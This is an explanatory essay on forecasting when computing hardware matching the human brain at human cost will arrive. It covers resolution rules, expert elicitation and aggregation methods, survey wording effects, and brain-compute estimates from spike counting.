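# Reporting calibrated uncertainty in forecasts of when human-level AI hardware arrives

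## What counts as human-level hardware and what a forecast of it states

Human-level hardware is hardware that performs as many computations per second as a human brain and costs no more than a human. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have been estimating when it will arrive for more than half a century, largely because the inputs look measurable. They can combine the long record of computing prices with rough figures from neuroscience for the brain to calculate roughly when computers will catch up.

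In December 2017, AI Impacts, a research group that studies when and how advanced AI may arrive, published a forecast of human-level hardware. *Human-level hardware timeline* puts the probability that such hardware already existed at 30%, the probability that it would arrive between publication and 2040 at 45%, and the probability of a later arrival at 25%. The group's total probability for "by 2040" is therefore 75%. The group adds, "We are not confident about these estimates."

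The forecast uses three quantities: how much computing a human brain does, how much computing a dollar buys today, and how fast computing gets cheaper. The waiting time depends on the size of the gap between the first two and how fast falling prices close it.

### The vocabulary

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s (FLOPS in some sources) is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware. Most disagreements in this field are so large that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

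Computers also have to move information between their parts, and on large machines this often takes more resources than the arithmetic. The traversed edges per second (TEPS) benchmark measures how well a computer moves information. The computer searches a large random network by following every link, or edge, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies the unit to the brain by estimating how many signals cross synapses, the links between neurons, each second.

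The 30%, 45% and 25% are credences, which are probabilities that express a person's degree of belief. They cannot be frequencies. For example, human-level hardware either existed by December 2017 or it did not, so the 30% describes how much the forecasters knew.

An interval is a range for an unknown quantity, with a coverage level that gives the probability that the true value lies inside. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive AI models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. AI Impacts, by contrast, gives a range of 0.3 to 30 billion FLOP/s per dollar for the hardware of 2017, with no coverage level. If the true value were 50 billion, a reader could not tell whether that was a mild surprise or a serious failure of the estimate.

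A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events they call 30% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of a track record, so nobody can judge it from one forecast of a one-time event.

### Early dates

The first forecasts were single dates. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) describes how the statistician I. J. Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and suggests that people would build an ultra-intelligent machine within a few decades. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reports his date for a machine of human ability as 1993, plus or minus ten years, and gives no coverage level for that range. Good started from an existing estimate of the brain's size, about 10¹² neurons, and assumed that components would keep shrinking.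 The range ended in 2003, and no such machine had been built by then.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) by comparing the retina with computer vision programs. He predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast different dates for hardware at different prices. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he assumed that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to match that by 2010, $1,000 of computing to match it around 2023, and one cent's worth to match it around 2037. Elsewhere in the essay, he expected personal computers to match it by around 2020.

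### Why hardware is not human-level AI

Good reasoned directly from shrinking components to an intelligent machine, which requires an assumption about software. AI Impacts calls software human-level when it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does to produce anything a human can do. Human-level software running on human-level hardware produces human-level AI. With less efficient software, the same AI needs more hardware than a brain, and with more efficient software it needs less. Human-level AI could therefore arrive before human-level hardware or long after it.

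How long human-level AI takes to follow the hardware depends on how much of the difficulty lies in software, and opinions on that have differed widely. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, describes two extremes. The brain may run on easy ideas, so that the first group with enough hardware and a little persistence will match it, or it may rely on big algorithmic secrets that no affordable amount of hardware can replace. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, leaned strongly toward the second view in the 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy, his adviser, arguing that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins, and that existing computers were already sufficient.

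Even the hardware enthusiasts distinguished the hardware from the software. Kurzweil calls brain-scale hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In a reply to a critic from the same year, reproduced in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he dates the hardware to 2020 and the software to around 2030. Moravec said in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson that human intuition requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast processing (Hanson and Moravec, 1998).

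Readers can easily mistake a forecast of hardware for a forecast of AI. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a public list of predictions about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, includes Kurzweil's 2001 essay under the years 2023, 2049 and 2059. The essay gives those years for the price of computing, not for the arrival of AI. It predicts that $1,000 will buy one brain's worth of computing in 2023 and the computing of the entire human race in 2049, and that one cent will buy that same amount in 2059.

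Training, the process by which a system learns from data before anyone uses it, also takes computation. A machine as fast as a brain can run a brain-sized program if somebody has already produced the program, but producing it may take a far bigger machine. Moravec anticipated this in 1998, imagining factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of anything that fits in a robot, which would do the learning once and pass the results to many cheap copies.

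### The choices that fix the event

The phrase "as much computation as a brain, at human cost" leaves at least five things unspecified, and each of them affects the forecast date.

AI Impacts describes the cost of human-level hardware inconsistently within one page. The definition mentions the cost of "running a human brain", while the calculation uses a human who earns very roughly $100 an hour. Over three years of continuous use, $100 an hour pays for a machine of about $2.6 million. Taken literally, running a brain costs a fifth of a cent an hour, 50,000 times less than the wage, if electricity is ten cents per kilowatt-hour and the brain draws about 20 watts, a figure from the online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. AI Impacts clearly meant the wage, since it labels its headline estimate "at human cost" and uses $100 in the calculation.

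Moravec's price threshold was much lower. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and that owners of machines worth tens of millions of dollars would always have better uses for them than imitating one person. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, disagreed, because a $1,000 brain working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about $0.16 an hour and could earn several hundred times that. She expected someone to build an AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, which is roughly what a machine would be worth if it lasted three years and replaced a worker at around $50 an hour. Her threshold is a thousand times Moravec's, which brings the date forward by "a bit over a decade" on the same estimate of the brain.

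The arithmetic behind that decade applies to every other choice too. If price-performance improves tenfold every *d* years, raising the acceptable price by a factor *k* brings the date forward by *d* × log₁₀ *k* years. Grace took *d* to be about four, and a factor of 1,000 is three tenfold steps, so the shift is twelve years. By 2017 AI Impacts judged that prices were falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with a long-run pace of every four years. At the slower pace, the disagreement between Grace and Moravec shifts the date by 30 to 48 years, so a loose definition makes the date more uncertain when hardware improves more slowly.

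Moravec's own dates show the same thing over his career. As Moravec tells it, in 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble a brain's worth of computing in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he was thinking of a single supercomputer in about 20 years. In the mid-1980s the target became a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s a $1,000 one by about 2030. Over that time, his estimate of the brain's computing rose from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second, and his budget fell by a factor of a million or more. He found in the 1990s that hardware costs were falling faster than before, although the dates alone might suggest that he had lost faith in hardware.

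The forecast date also depends on which price trend the forecaster extrapolates. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in figures that Grace cites, estimated when a $1 million project could afford 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They got 2019 using the price trend for supercomputers and 2042 using the trend for commodity computers.

Whether hardware counts as human-level also depends on which of the brain's capacities it has to match. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* estimated what it would cost to match the brain's arithmetic, communication and long-term storage at 2015 prices, spreading the cost over five years. Arithmetic cost anywhere from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour, mostly because estimates of the brain's capacity differ so widely. Communication, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, and storage cost less than ten cents an hour. Compared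 with a human paid $100 an hour, storage had been cheaper since long before 2015, communication was still more expensive, and arithmetic could be either, depending on the brain estimate used. AI Impacts expected the price of matching the brain's TEPS to reach $100 an hour in roughly seven to thirteen years, but called this highly uncertain.

These costs do not simply add up, because hardware bought for communication also provides arithmetic. If a working substitute for a brain needs all three at once, it cannot arrive until the last of them does. The 2017 forecast is in FLOP/s, but its brain figure was converted from TEPS. AI Impacts (2015) found that a small sample of computers delivered about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, and applied that ratio to the brain. Anyone who uses the forecast therefore accepts this conversion.

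A FLOP/s count also depends on numerical precision, which is easier to overlook. Computers can store each number in 64 bits, 32, or 16 or fewer, and arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster. The Chip Letter's *GPU Compute* estimated how much computing 550,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a processor for AI work, would add to the world's total. The estimate was 14 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 64 bits and 400 × 10¹⁸, nearly 30 times as much, in the chip's 32-bit "tensor" format, which suits AI. Nobody knows which precision corresponds to what neurons do. In its price estimate for November 2017, AI Impacts gave one range, $0.03 to $3 per billion FLOP/s, for "single or double precision" (32 or 64 bits).

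Manufacturers quote a chip's speed in peak FLOP/s, which it reaches only on a perfectly balanced workload. Real programs leave part of the hardware idle while it waits for data, and *Transformative AI and Compute* calls the fraction in use the utilization. A forecaster who compares a chip's peak speed with an estimate of what a brain actually achieves overstates the chip's relative speed.

The table applies the formula to four of these choices. The one-third utilization is an illustration.

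| Choice | Factor between the options | Shift if prices fall tenfold every 4 years | Shift if they fall tenfold every 10 to 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $100-an-hour human, or a brain's electricity | 50,000 | 19 years | 47 to 75 years |
| A $1 million project, or a $1,000 machine | 1,000 | 12 years | 30 to 48 years |
| 32-bit tensor arithmetic, or 64-bit | about 29 | 6 years | 15 to 23 years |
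| Peak speed, or one third of it | 3 | 2 years | 5 to 8 years |

The last choice, which may matter most, is whether to count the hardware needed to run a human-level system or the hardware needed to train one. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the brain at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the speed of one H100. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading machines used to train AI contain more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars, far more than a person costs. But the owner trains a system once and can then run as many copies as the available chips can hold, so it would be odd to charge the whole training cost to one copy. The AI Impacts definition counts the hardware needed to run a system. This is reasonable as long as readers do not take the resulting date as the time when someone could first afford to create a human-level system.

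### An event that nobody would notice

Nothing visible happens when the price of computing crosses the human level. Human-level AI may not appear then, because the software may not exist, and price lists can't identify the crossing, because people don't agree on where the threshold is.

Human-level hardware may well have arrived already. If one H100 matches a brain, it is far cheaper than a $100-an-hour human. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that the chip rented for more than $8 an hour at the height of demand and later for about $2. AI Impacts' higher estimates for the brain, 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, make the comparison less clear. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, matching the brain would take 10 to 340 H100s, or $20 to $680 an hour at the $2 rate, a range that runs from well below the human wage to well above it. This calculation is rough because it assumes the chips run at their rated speed and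 ignores communication, but it shows how someone who knows the prices can still be unsure whether human-level hardware has arrived.

Grace had run into the same difficulty in 2015. On Moravec's estimate of the brain, human-level hardware cost about $3 an hour by then, and it had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour human in about 2009. If Moravec's estimate, the unit conversion and the prices were all right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It had not, so at least one of these four assumptions was wrong. If people could be sure that human-level hardware had arrived unnoticed, they could rule out the view that hardware is nearly all that matters. Since they cannot be sure, AI Impacts draws a weaker conclusion, calling its result "some evidence against hardware progress being so important".

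A forecast of an event that nobody would notice is also hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, observed in a text last updated in 2016 that forecasters of human-level AI rarely say precisely what capability they mean, so nobody can tell how to combine their forecasts. The remedy is a resolution rule, a stated test by which everyone can tell whether the event has happened.

Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will pass a version of the Turing test by 2029 is a good model for forecasts of human-level hardware. In the test, judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Under the terms that Shah and colleagues set out, three judges each interview three humans and one AI for two hours apiece, and the machine passes if at least two judges take it for a human. People will not argue about whether a machine has passed, even if they think the test a poor measure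 of intelligence. Forecasters on the website Metaculus could therefore follow one question for years, and their collective probability rose from 26% in May 2020 to 80% in late October 2024.

For human-level hardware a rule of the same kind might read:

> The event occurs on the first day when any customer can rent, at a publicly listed price of at most $100 an hour in 2017 dollars, one connected system that has at least 100 terabytes of storage and sustains 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision for 24 hours on a published test program. Each January, a panel named in advance rents the cheapest candidate, runs the program and publishes the result.

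The rule specifies the cost standard, the precision and the use, which covers running but not training. The word "sustains" means that peak speeds don't count. The storage figure is the top of AI Impacts' range for the brain. A forecaster who thinks communication is the bottleneck would add a minimum TEPS score, and would probably have to forecast a later date.

The speed of 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is also the top of AI Impacts' range. At the bottom of the range, 10¹⁶, a few dozen rented H100s would probably meet the rule already, leaving nothing to forecast. Either number is a stipulation, because no panel can run the test program on a brain. The rule therefore splits the original forecast into two credences, one that a system of the stated speed and price will be on the market by 2040, and one that this speed is at least what a brain achieves. The first can be checked in 2040, but settling the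 second requires neuroscience and some agreement about what it means for a brain to compute. AI Impacts' 30% for "already happened" combines the two, so even a complete price list could not have shown in 2017 whether the event had occurred.

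## Asking experts for a probability distribution

Once a resolution rule defines the event, someone has to supply the probabilities. Elicitation is a procedure for getting a person to state their beliefs as probabilities. In *Expert elicitation*, the statistician Jeremy Oakley describes two difficult tasks for the interviewer. The first is to help the expert think carefully about uncertainty without being over- or underconfident. The second is to build a full probability distribution from a few simple judgements.

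AI Impacts' 2017 forecast gave a 30% probability that human-level hardware had already arrived and a 75% probability that it would arrive by 2040. These are two points on a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the event has happened by each year, and they leave much of the curve undetermined. A straight line between them reaches 50% in about 2028. A curve that climbs steeply at first reaches 50% years sooner, and nothing in the forecast favours either shape. The forecast gives no probability for any year after 2040, so the remaining 25% could mean arrival in 2045 or never.

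### From a question to a curve

Suppose that in 2026 an interviewer asks a chip engineer in what year a customer will first be able to rent 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for $100 an hour. (The engineer and her answers are imaginary.)

People who ask experts for a probability distribution first make sure that everyone means the same event. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should perhaps have explained "most" as well, because most professions are not the same as the professions that most people work in.

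The interviewer and the engineer also have to agree on the forecast's assumptions. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If the engineer assumes the same, her dates don't account for the possibility of a war that stops chip production in Taiwan, and a reader who forgets the assumption will expect the hardware too early.

Even when an event is clearly defined, experts may not give its probability unless the question asks for it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each of several scenarios as the closest to reality. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities. But an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one whose best guess is 23%,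 and neither has said how likely rapid progress is. The institute changed the wording after criticism, according to a reader's comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Once the question is settled, the interviewer asks for the extremes before the middle, because people who start from a best guess tend to add too small a margin on each side. The engineer names 2027 as the earliest plausible year and 2060 as the latest. The interviewer then asks her to imagine that it is 2061 and nobody offers such a system, and to explain why. If she can explain it easily, 2060 was too early for her latest plausible year.

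The interviewer then asks for probabilities. The UK government's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* describes four ways to do this with a single expert. In the bisection method, the engineer names the year that she thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after, then divides the period on each side in the same way. She says 2035, then 2031 and 2042. In the tertile method, she would name two years that divide the future into three equally likely periods. In the probability method, the interviewer chooses the years and she gives the chance that the event happens by each. In the trial roulette method, she distributes chips across a row of time periods, using, for example, twenty chips that each represent a 5% probability.

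The interviewer can check the expert's bisection answers by offering an imaginary prize for a correct bet. The expert should be equally willing to bet on the event happening before 2031, between 2031 and 2035, between 2035 and 2042, or after 2042. If she would rather take the last bet, the years she gave are too early.

The interviewer now fits a curve to the engineer's three dates, which are 5, 9 and 16 years after 2026. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, fits them almost exactly. It also yields probabilities she didn't give, including a 5% chance of the event happening before about 2028 and a 5% chance of it happening after about 2063.

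The interviewer reads these back to her. Perhaps she accepts the small chance of a date after 2060, but adds that prices might stop falling altogether and puts 10% on nobody ever offering such a system. A lognormal curve can't express this, because it always rises toward 100%. The interviewer therefore scales the curve so that it levels off at 90%. Her 50% year moves only from 2035 to 2036, while the year by which she is 75% sure moves from 2042 to about 2047.

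Large surveys rarely include this last step. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent who forecast a milestone gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a gamma curve to them. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that respondents typed their numbers into boxes and never saw the curve.

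Some of the fitted curves misrepresent respondents' answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which raises the odds from nine to one to thousands to one. Adamczewski attributes this to the fitting rule, which treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. He estimates that the rule produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. When he used curves that pass through all three points, the average over all respondents hardly changed. A bad fit matters more in a group of three experts, because each curve makes up a third of the result.

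Feedback also catches contradictions. After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the median answers of the superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. They gave 3.75% for such a year by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The experts in the tournament gave 16% and 10%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later date cannot have the lower probability, and an interviewer would have quickly noticed the error.

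### Protocols for groups

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, generally recommends asking several experts, to bring together the range of knowledge in a field. But people in a group defer to whoever speaks first or is most senior. Several protocols are designed to combine the experts' knowledge while avoiding this deference.

SHELF is a package of instructions, templates and software that Oakley developed with Anthony O'Hagan at the University of Sheffield. According to the outline of O'Hagan's lecture *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, the experts first make individual judgements, and the facilitator fits a curve to each. The experts then discuss their differences and agree on a single set of judgements, which the facilitator turns into the final curve. Starting in private prevents the first speaker from setting everyone's number, and the discussion lets experts learn relevant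 facts they had missed. The facilitator asks what a rational outsider would conclude after hearing the whole discussion, so the experts can agree on an answer without all believing the same thing. They may still feel pressure to agree, though, and the result depends a good deal on the facilitator.

Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts instead of seeking agreement among them. The analyst mixes the real questions with calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For hardware, these could be about the prices of particular chips in past years. Experts get more weight in the combined distribution if their intervals contain the true answers about as often as they should and are still narrow enough to be useful. A famous expert who does poorly on these questions therefore counts for little. The method's weakness is that skill at recalling chip prices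 may have little to do with skill at forecasting them fifteen years ahead.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) lets experts share information without having to agree. Each expert gives a private estimate, sees the others' estimates, discusses the reasons for them, and then gives a second private estimate. The facilitator combines the second estimates arithmetically.

The older Delphi method does the same at a distance, through anonymous rounds of questionnaires. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study of AI risks, published in June 2026, in which MIT researchers used this method. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 risks, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. They still disagreed widely about which risks mattered most, which suggests that the procedure had not simply pushed them into agreement.

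All of these protocols work best when every expert can judge the quantity in question. Few people know both neuroscience and the chip industry, so most of a panel asked for the date of human-level hardware would be guessing at half of the problem. It makes more sense to ask neuroscientists how much computing the brain does and engineers what computing will cost, then combine the two distributions.

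### How the wording moves the date

Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability of each milestone by fixed years, and the other half for the years at which the probability would reach fixed levels. Both halves were describing the same kind of curve, so their answers should have agreed. The table gives Adamczewski's medians of the raw answers for high-level machine intelligence, which Grace's team defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

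| What the researchers fixed | What respondents supplied | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% | Years from the survey | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| 10, 20 and 40 years from the survey | Probabilities | 10%, 30% and 50% |

People who supplied years put a 50% chance at 20 years, and people who supplied probabilities put it at 40. The fitted curves reach 50% after 17 and 34 years, respectively. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Their headline date of 2047 therefore falls between about 2040, from the people who supplied years, and about 2057, from those who supplied probabilities.

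The effect also appears in other years' samples. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, analysed the forecasts of 296 machine learning researchers, most of them collected in 2019. They found that asking for the year at a fixed probability produced timelines 57% shorter than asking for the probability by a fixed year. The difference was in the same direction in 2016.

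AI Impacts' hardware forecast also gives probabilities for fixed years. If forecasters respond to hardware questions as AI researchers respond to questions about AI, then asking for the year by which the chance reaches 50% would have given an earlier date than the published numbers suggest. The easiest precaution is to ask both ways and report how much the answers differ.

Grace and colleagues found a larger gap between the answers to two similar questions. The 50% date was 2047 among respondents asked when machines would be able to do every task, and 2116 among those asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. But the questionnaires also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and only the people asked about occupations had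 first thought about surgeons, truck drivers and other specific workers. The team cannot say which of these differences matters.

The gap persisted in the fourth round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the new dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Both are earlier than in 2023, but they are still 56 years apart. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% of the recipients answered, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its recipients. The answers were also more than 18 months old on publication, which is a long time given that opinions moved by twelve years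 between 2022 and 2023.

People who cite such surveys then choose which dates to report. Adamczewski looked at twenty papers that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, which is the earlier of the two, and one gave both.

A person's verbal and numerical answers can also be inconsistent. After the 2022 tournament, about 26% of the superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence at least an even chance by 2070, while about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. For the experts, Hadshar gives figures of about 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly explain these gaps. Agreeing with a sentence seems to require less conviction than writing down 50%, which is a good reason not to convert a survey's "likely" into a probability.

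How a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to human existence, some of them after seeing example odds for other rare events. The answers to the two versions of the question differed by nearly six orders of magnitude.

### Combining the answers

Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses. The median respondent gave 2040 as the year by which there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The mean was 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years. This standard deviation can't be read as an ordinary "plus or minus" around the mean, because the range would begin in 1928.

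The mean and median differ because the answers are skewed toward late dates. Respondents couldn't pick a year before 2012, but they could pick any year up to 5000. A single respondent who picked 5000 instead of 2040 would have raised the mean by about 18 years and barely changed the median. The gap is even larger in the raw answers to the 2023 survey. The median answer for when high-level machine intelligence would be 90% likely was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000 years.

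Seven respondents ticked "never" for the 50% question, and 28, about a sixth of the sample, ticked it for the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of both the mean and the median. Only the median could have included them, because "never" counts as later than any year. Leaving them out makes the published 90% dates look earlier than respondents as a whole expected.

A median still depends on who is in the sample. Seventy-two responses came from people who had attended two linked conferences on artificial general intelligence, and their median was 2040, the same as the overall median. The medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050.

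An analyst can combine the probabilities that experts give for one fixed year instead of combining years. If three experts put the chance of human-level hardware by 2040 at 2%, 60% and 75%, the median is 60% and the average is 46%. A third option is to average the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), for an event with probability *p*. The three log-odds are −3.89, 0.41 and 1.10. Their average is −0.80, which converts back to a probability of 31%.

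Now suppose that the sceptic says 0.1% instead of 2%.

| Rule | Sceptic says 2% | Sceptic says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 60% | 60% |
| Average of the probabilities | 46% | 45% |
| Average of the log-odds | 31% | 14% |

The same three people's answers can produce a headline figure of 60% or 14%. If the sceptic said zero, averaging the log-odds would give zero whatever the others thought. This is a practical problem because many respondents to the AI surveys answer 0% or 100%. Adamczewski could average the log-odds only after replacing the most extreme answers with less extreme ones, and the result depended heavily on the replacements he chose.

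The best way to combine the experts' probabilities depends on why they disagree. If each expert is well calibrated and has separate evidence, a confident sceptic probably knows something the others don't, and averaging log-odds gives that confidence more weight. If one of the three has the right model and nobody can tell which, an onlooker's credence should equal the average of their probabilities. Disagreement about human-level hardware looks more like the second case, since much of it comes from incompatible estimates of the brain's computing power. This favours averaging the probabilities and printing the three original answers beside the result. The median limits how far any one expert can move the result, but with three experts it adopts one person's view and ignores how far away the others are.

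In large surveys, the rule for combining experts' answers affects the 50% date less than the dates for lower and higher probabilities. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the fitted curves' parameters, whereas earlier researchers had averaged the probabilities for each year. Both methods put the 50% date close to 2060, but the median method gave a steeper curve, with less chance of a very early or very late arrival. For the 2023 question about occupations, the averaged curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. When Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and took medians, he got 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He says his confidence that the median is an improvement is "very low".

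A combined curve also hides how much the experts disagree. Adamczewski found that the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. The published graphs included a band around the average, but it showed how precisely the researchers had measured that average. With thousands of respondents the band is narrow, and it would stay narrow even if half of them said "soon" and the other half "never".

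### Hardware questions and narrow intervals

Müller and Bostrom, Zhang and colleagues, and Grace and colleagues all asked when AI would arrive, but none of them asked when computers would match a brain at human cost. Two of the surveys covered how much hardware matters to AI progress, but their results don't give a date for human-level hardware. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 37% of respondents ticked "faster computing hardware" among the approaches likely to contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. On average, respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed it the most.

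The 2022 tournament is an exception, at least for prices. One question asked forecasters for five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, for the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question of this kind. Their median forecasts imply that prices halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, or fall tenfold in about 14 years, which is within the 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts gave in 2017. Participants also forecast AI progress. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date for a system that could pass four stated tests was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120.

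Their forecast for 2024 was too pessimistic. Converted into the number of operations a dollar buys over a chip's working life, the median was 7 × 10¹⁷ and the 90% interval ran from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Forecasting closed at the end of October 2022. By 2023, the research group Epoch had published an estimate for current hardware that was already above the interval, more than a year ahead of the forecast.

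Psychologists have found that when people give 90% intervals for facts they only half know, such as the year of an invention, the true answer falls outside the interval far more than 10% of the time. Asking for a wider interval helps less than one would hope, because people tend to give a range that sounds informative, whatever coverage level the interviewer names. An interviewer can get around this by asking for the lower and upper limits separately, or by proposing a range and asking how likely it is to contain the true answer. If an engineer says she is 90% sure the hardware will arrive between 2028 and 2063, but gives only 70% when later asked how likely that range is, the 70% is probably closer to what she believes.

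One missed interval is weak evidence, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one 90% interval in ten. The comparison also depends on Epoch's estimate, which may not measure exactly the price the question specified. But Hadshar found a simpler cause in the teams' written reasoning. Some forecasters had started from outdated prices and unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. Giving forecasters current prices before the first question would have prevented this mistake.

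## Estimating how much computing a brain does

Neuroscientists have no instrument that measures how much computing a brain does. AI Impacts estimates that it does between 10^13.5 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The top of this range is about 300 billion times the bottom. If computing prices fall tenfold every ten years, that gap alone can move a forecast date by more than a century.

The range is so wide mostly because nobody knows which of the brain's physical details matter for thinking. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to simulate a brain at several levels of detail, and Joseph Carlsmith reports their figures in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). A model that treats neurons as populations takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one that follows every neuron's electrical pulses takes 10¹⁸, one that includes the chemistry inside the cells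 takes 10²⁵, and one that follows single molecules takes 10⁴³.

These estimates could all be correct, because they describe the computing needed for different simulations. They conflict only when someone claims that a particular level of simulation is detailed enough to reproduce what a brain can do. When Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants at a workshop on brain emulation, they seemed to agree that the right level lay between the pulses and the chemistry. The estimates within that range still span seven orders of magnitude. The estimate for a given level is also open to dispute. Carlsmith points out that the figure of 10¹⁸ does not fit the method behind the others, which would give 10¹⁹ (10¹⁵ components, at ten operations each, updated 1,000 times a second).

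### Counting spikes

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked what speed would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can, given the right software. He tried four methods and gave the most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's signals. A process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

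Neurons signal mainly by firing spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that travel to the synapses and raise or lower the voltage of the neurons on the other side. The basic calculation multiplies three numbers:

> 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second
>
> 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 1 to 100 operations per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

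The low figure of one operation per spike is based on treating each spike as a single addition to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure allows for more complicated effects. For example, Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that it takes 40 operations to track how the effect of one spike rises and fades over 20 milliseconds.

Many earlier forecasters assumed that neurons fire around 100 times a second, which would raise the result at least a hundredfold. Carlsmith chose a much lower rate because the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. At 1.8 spikes per second the neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to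 pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

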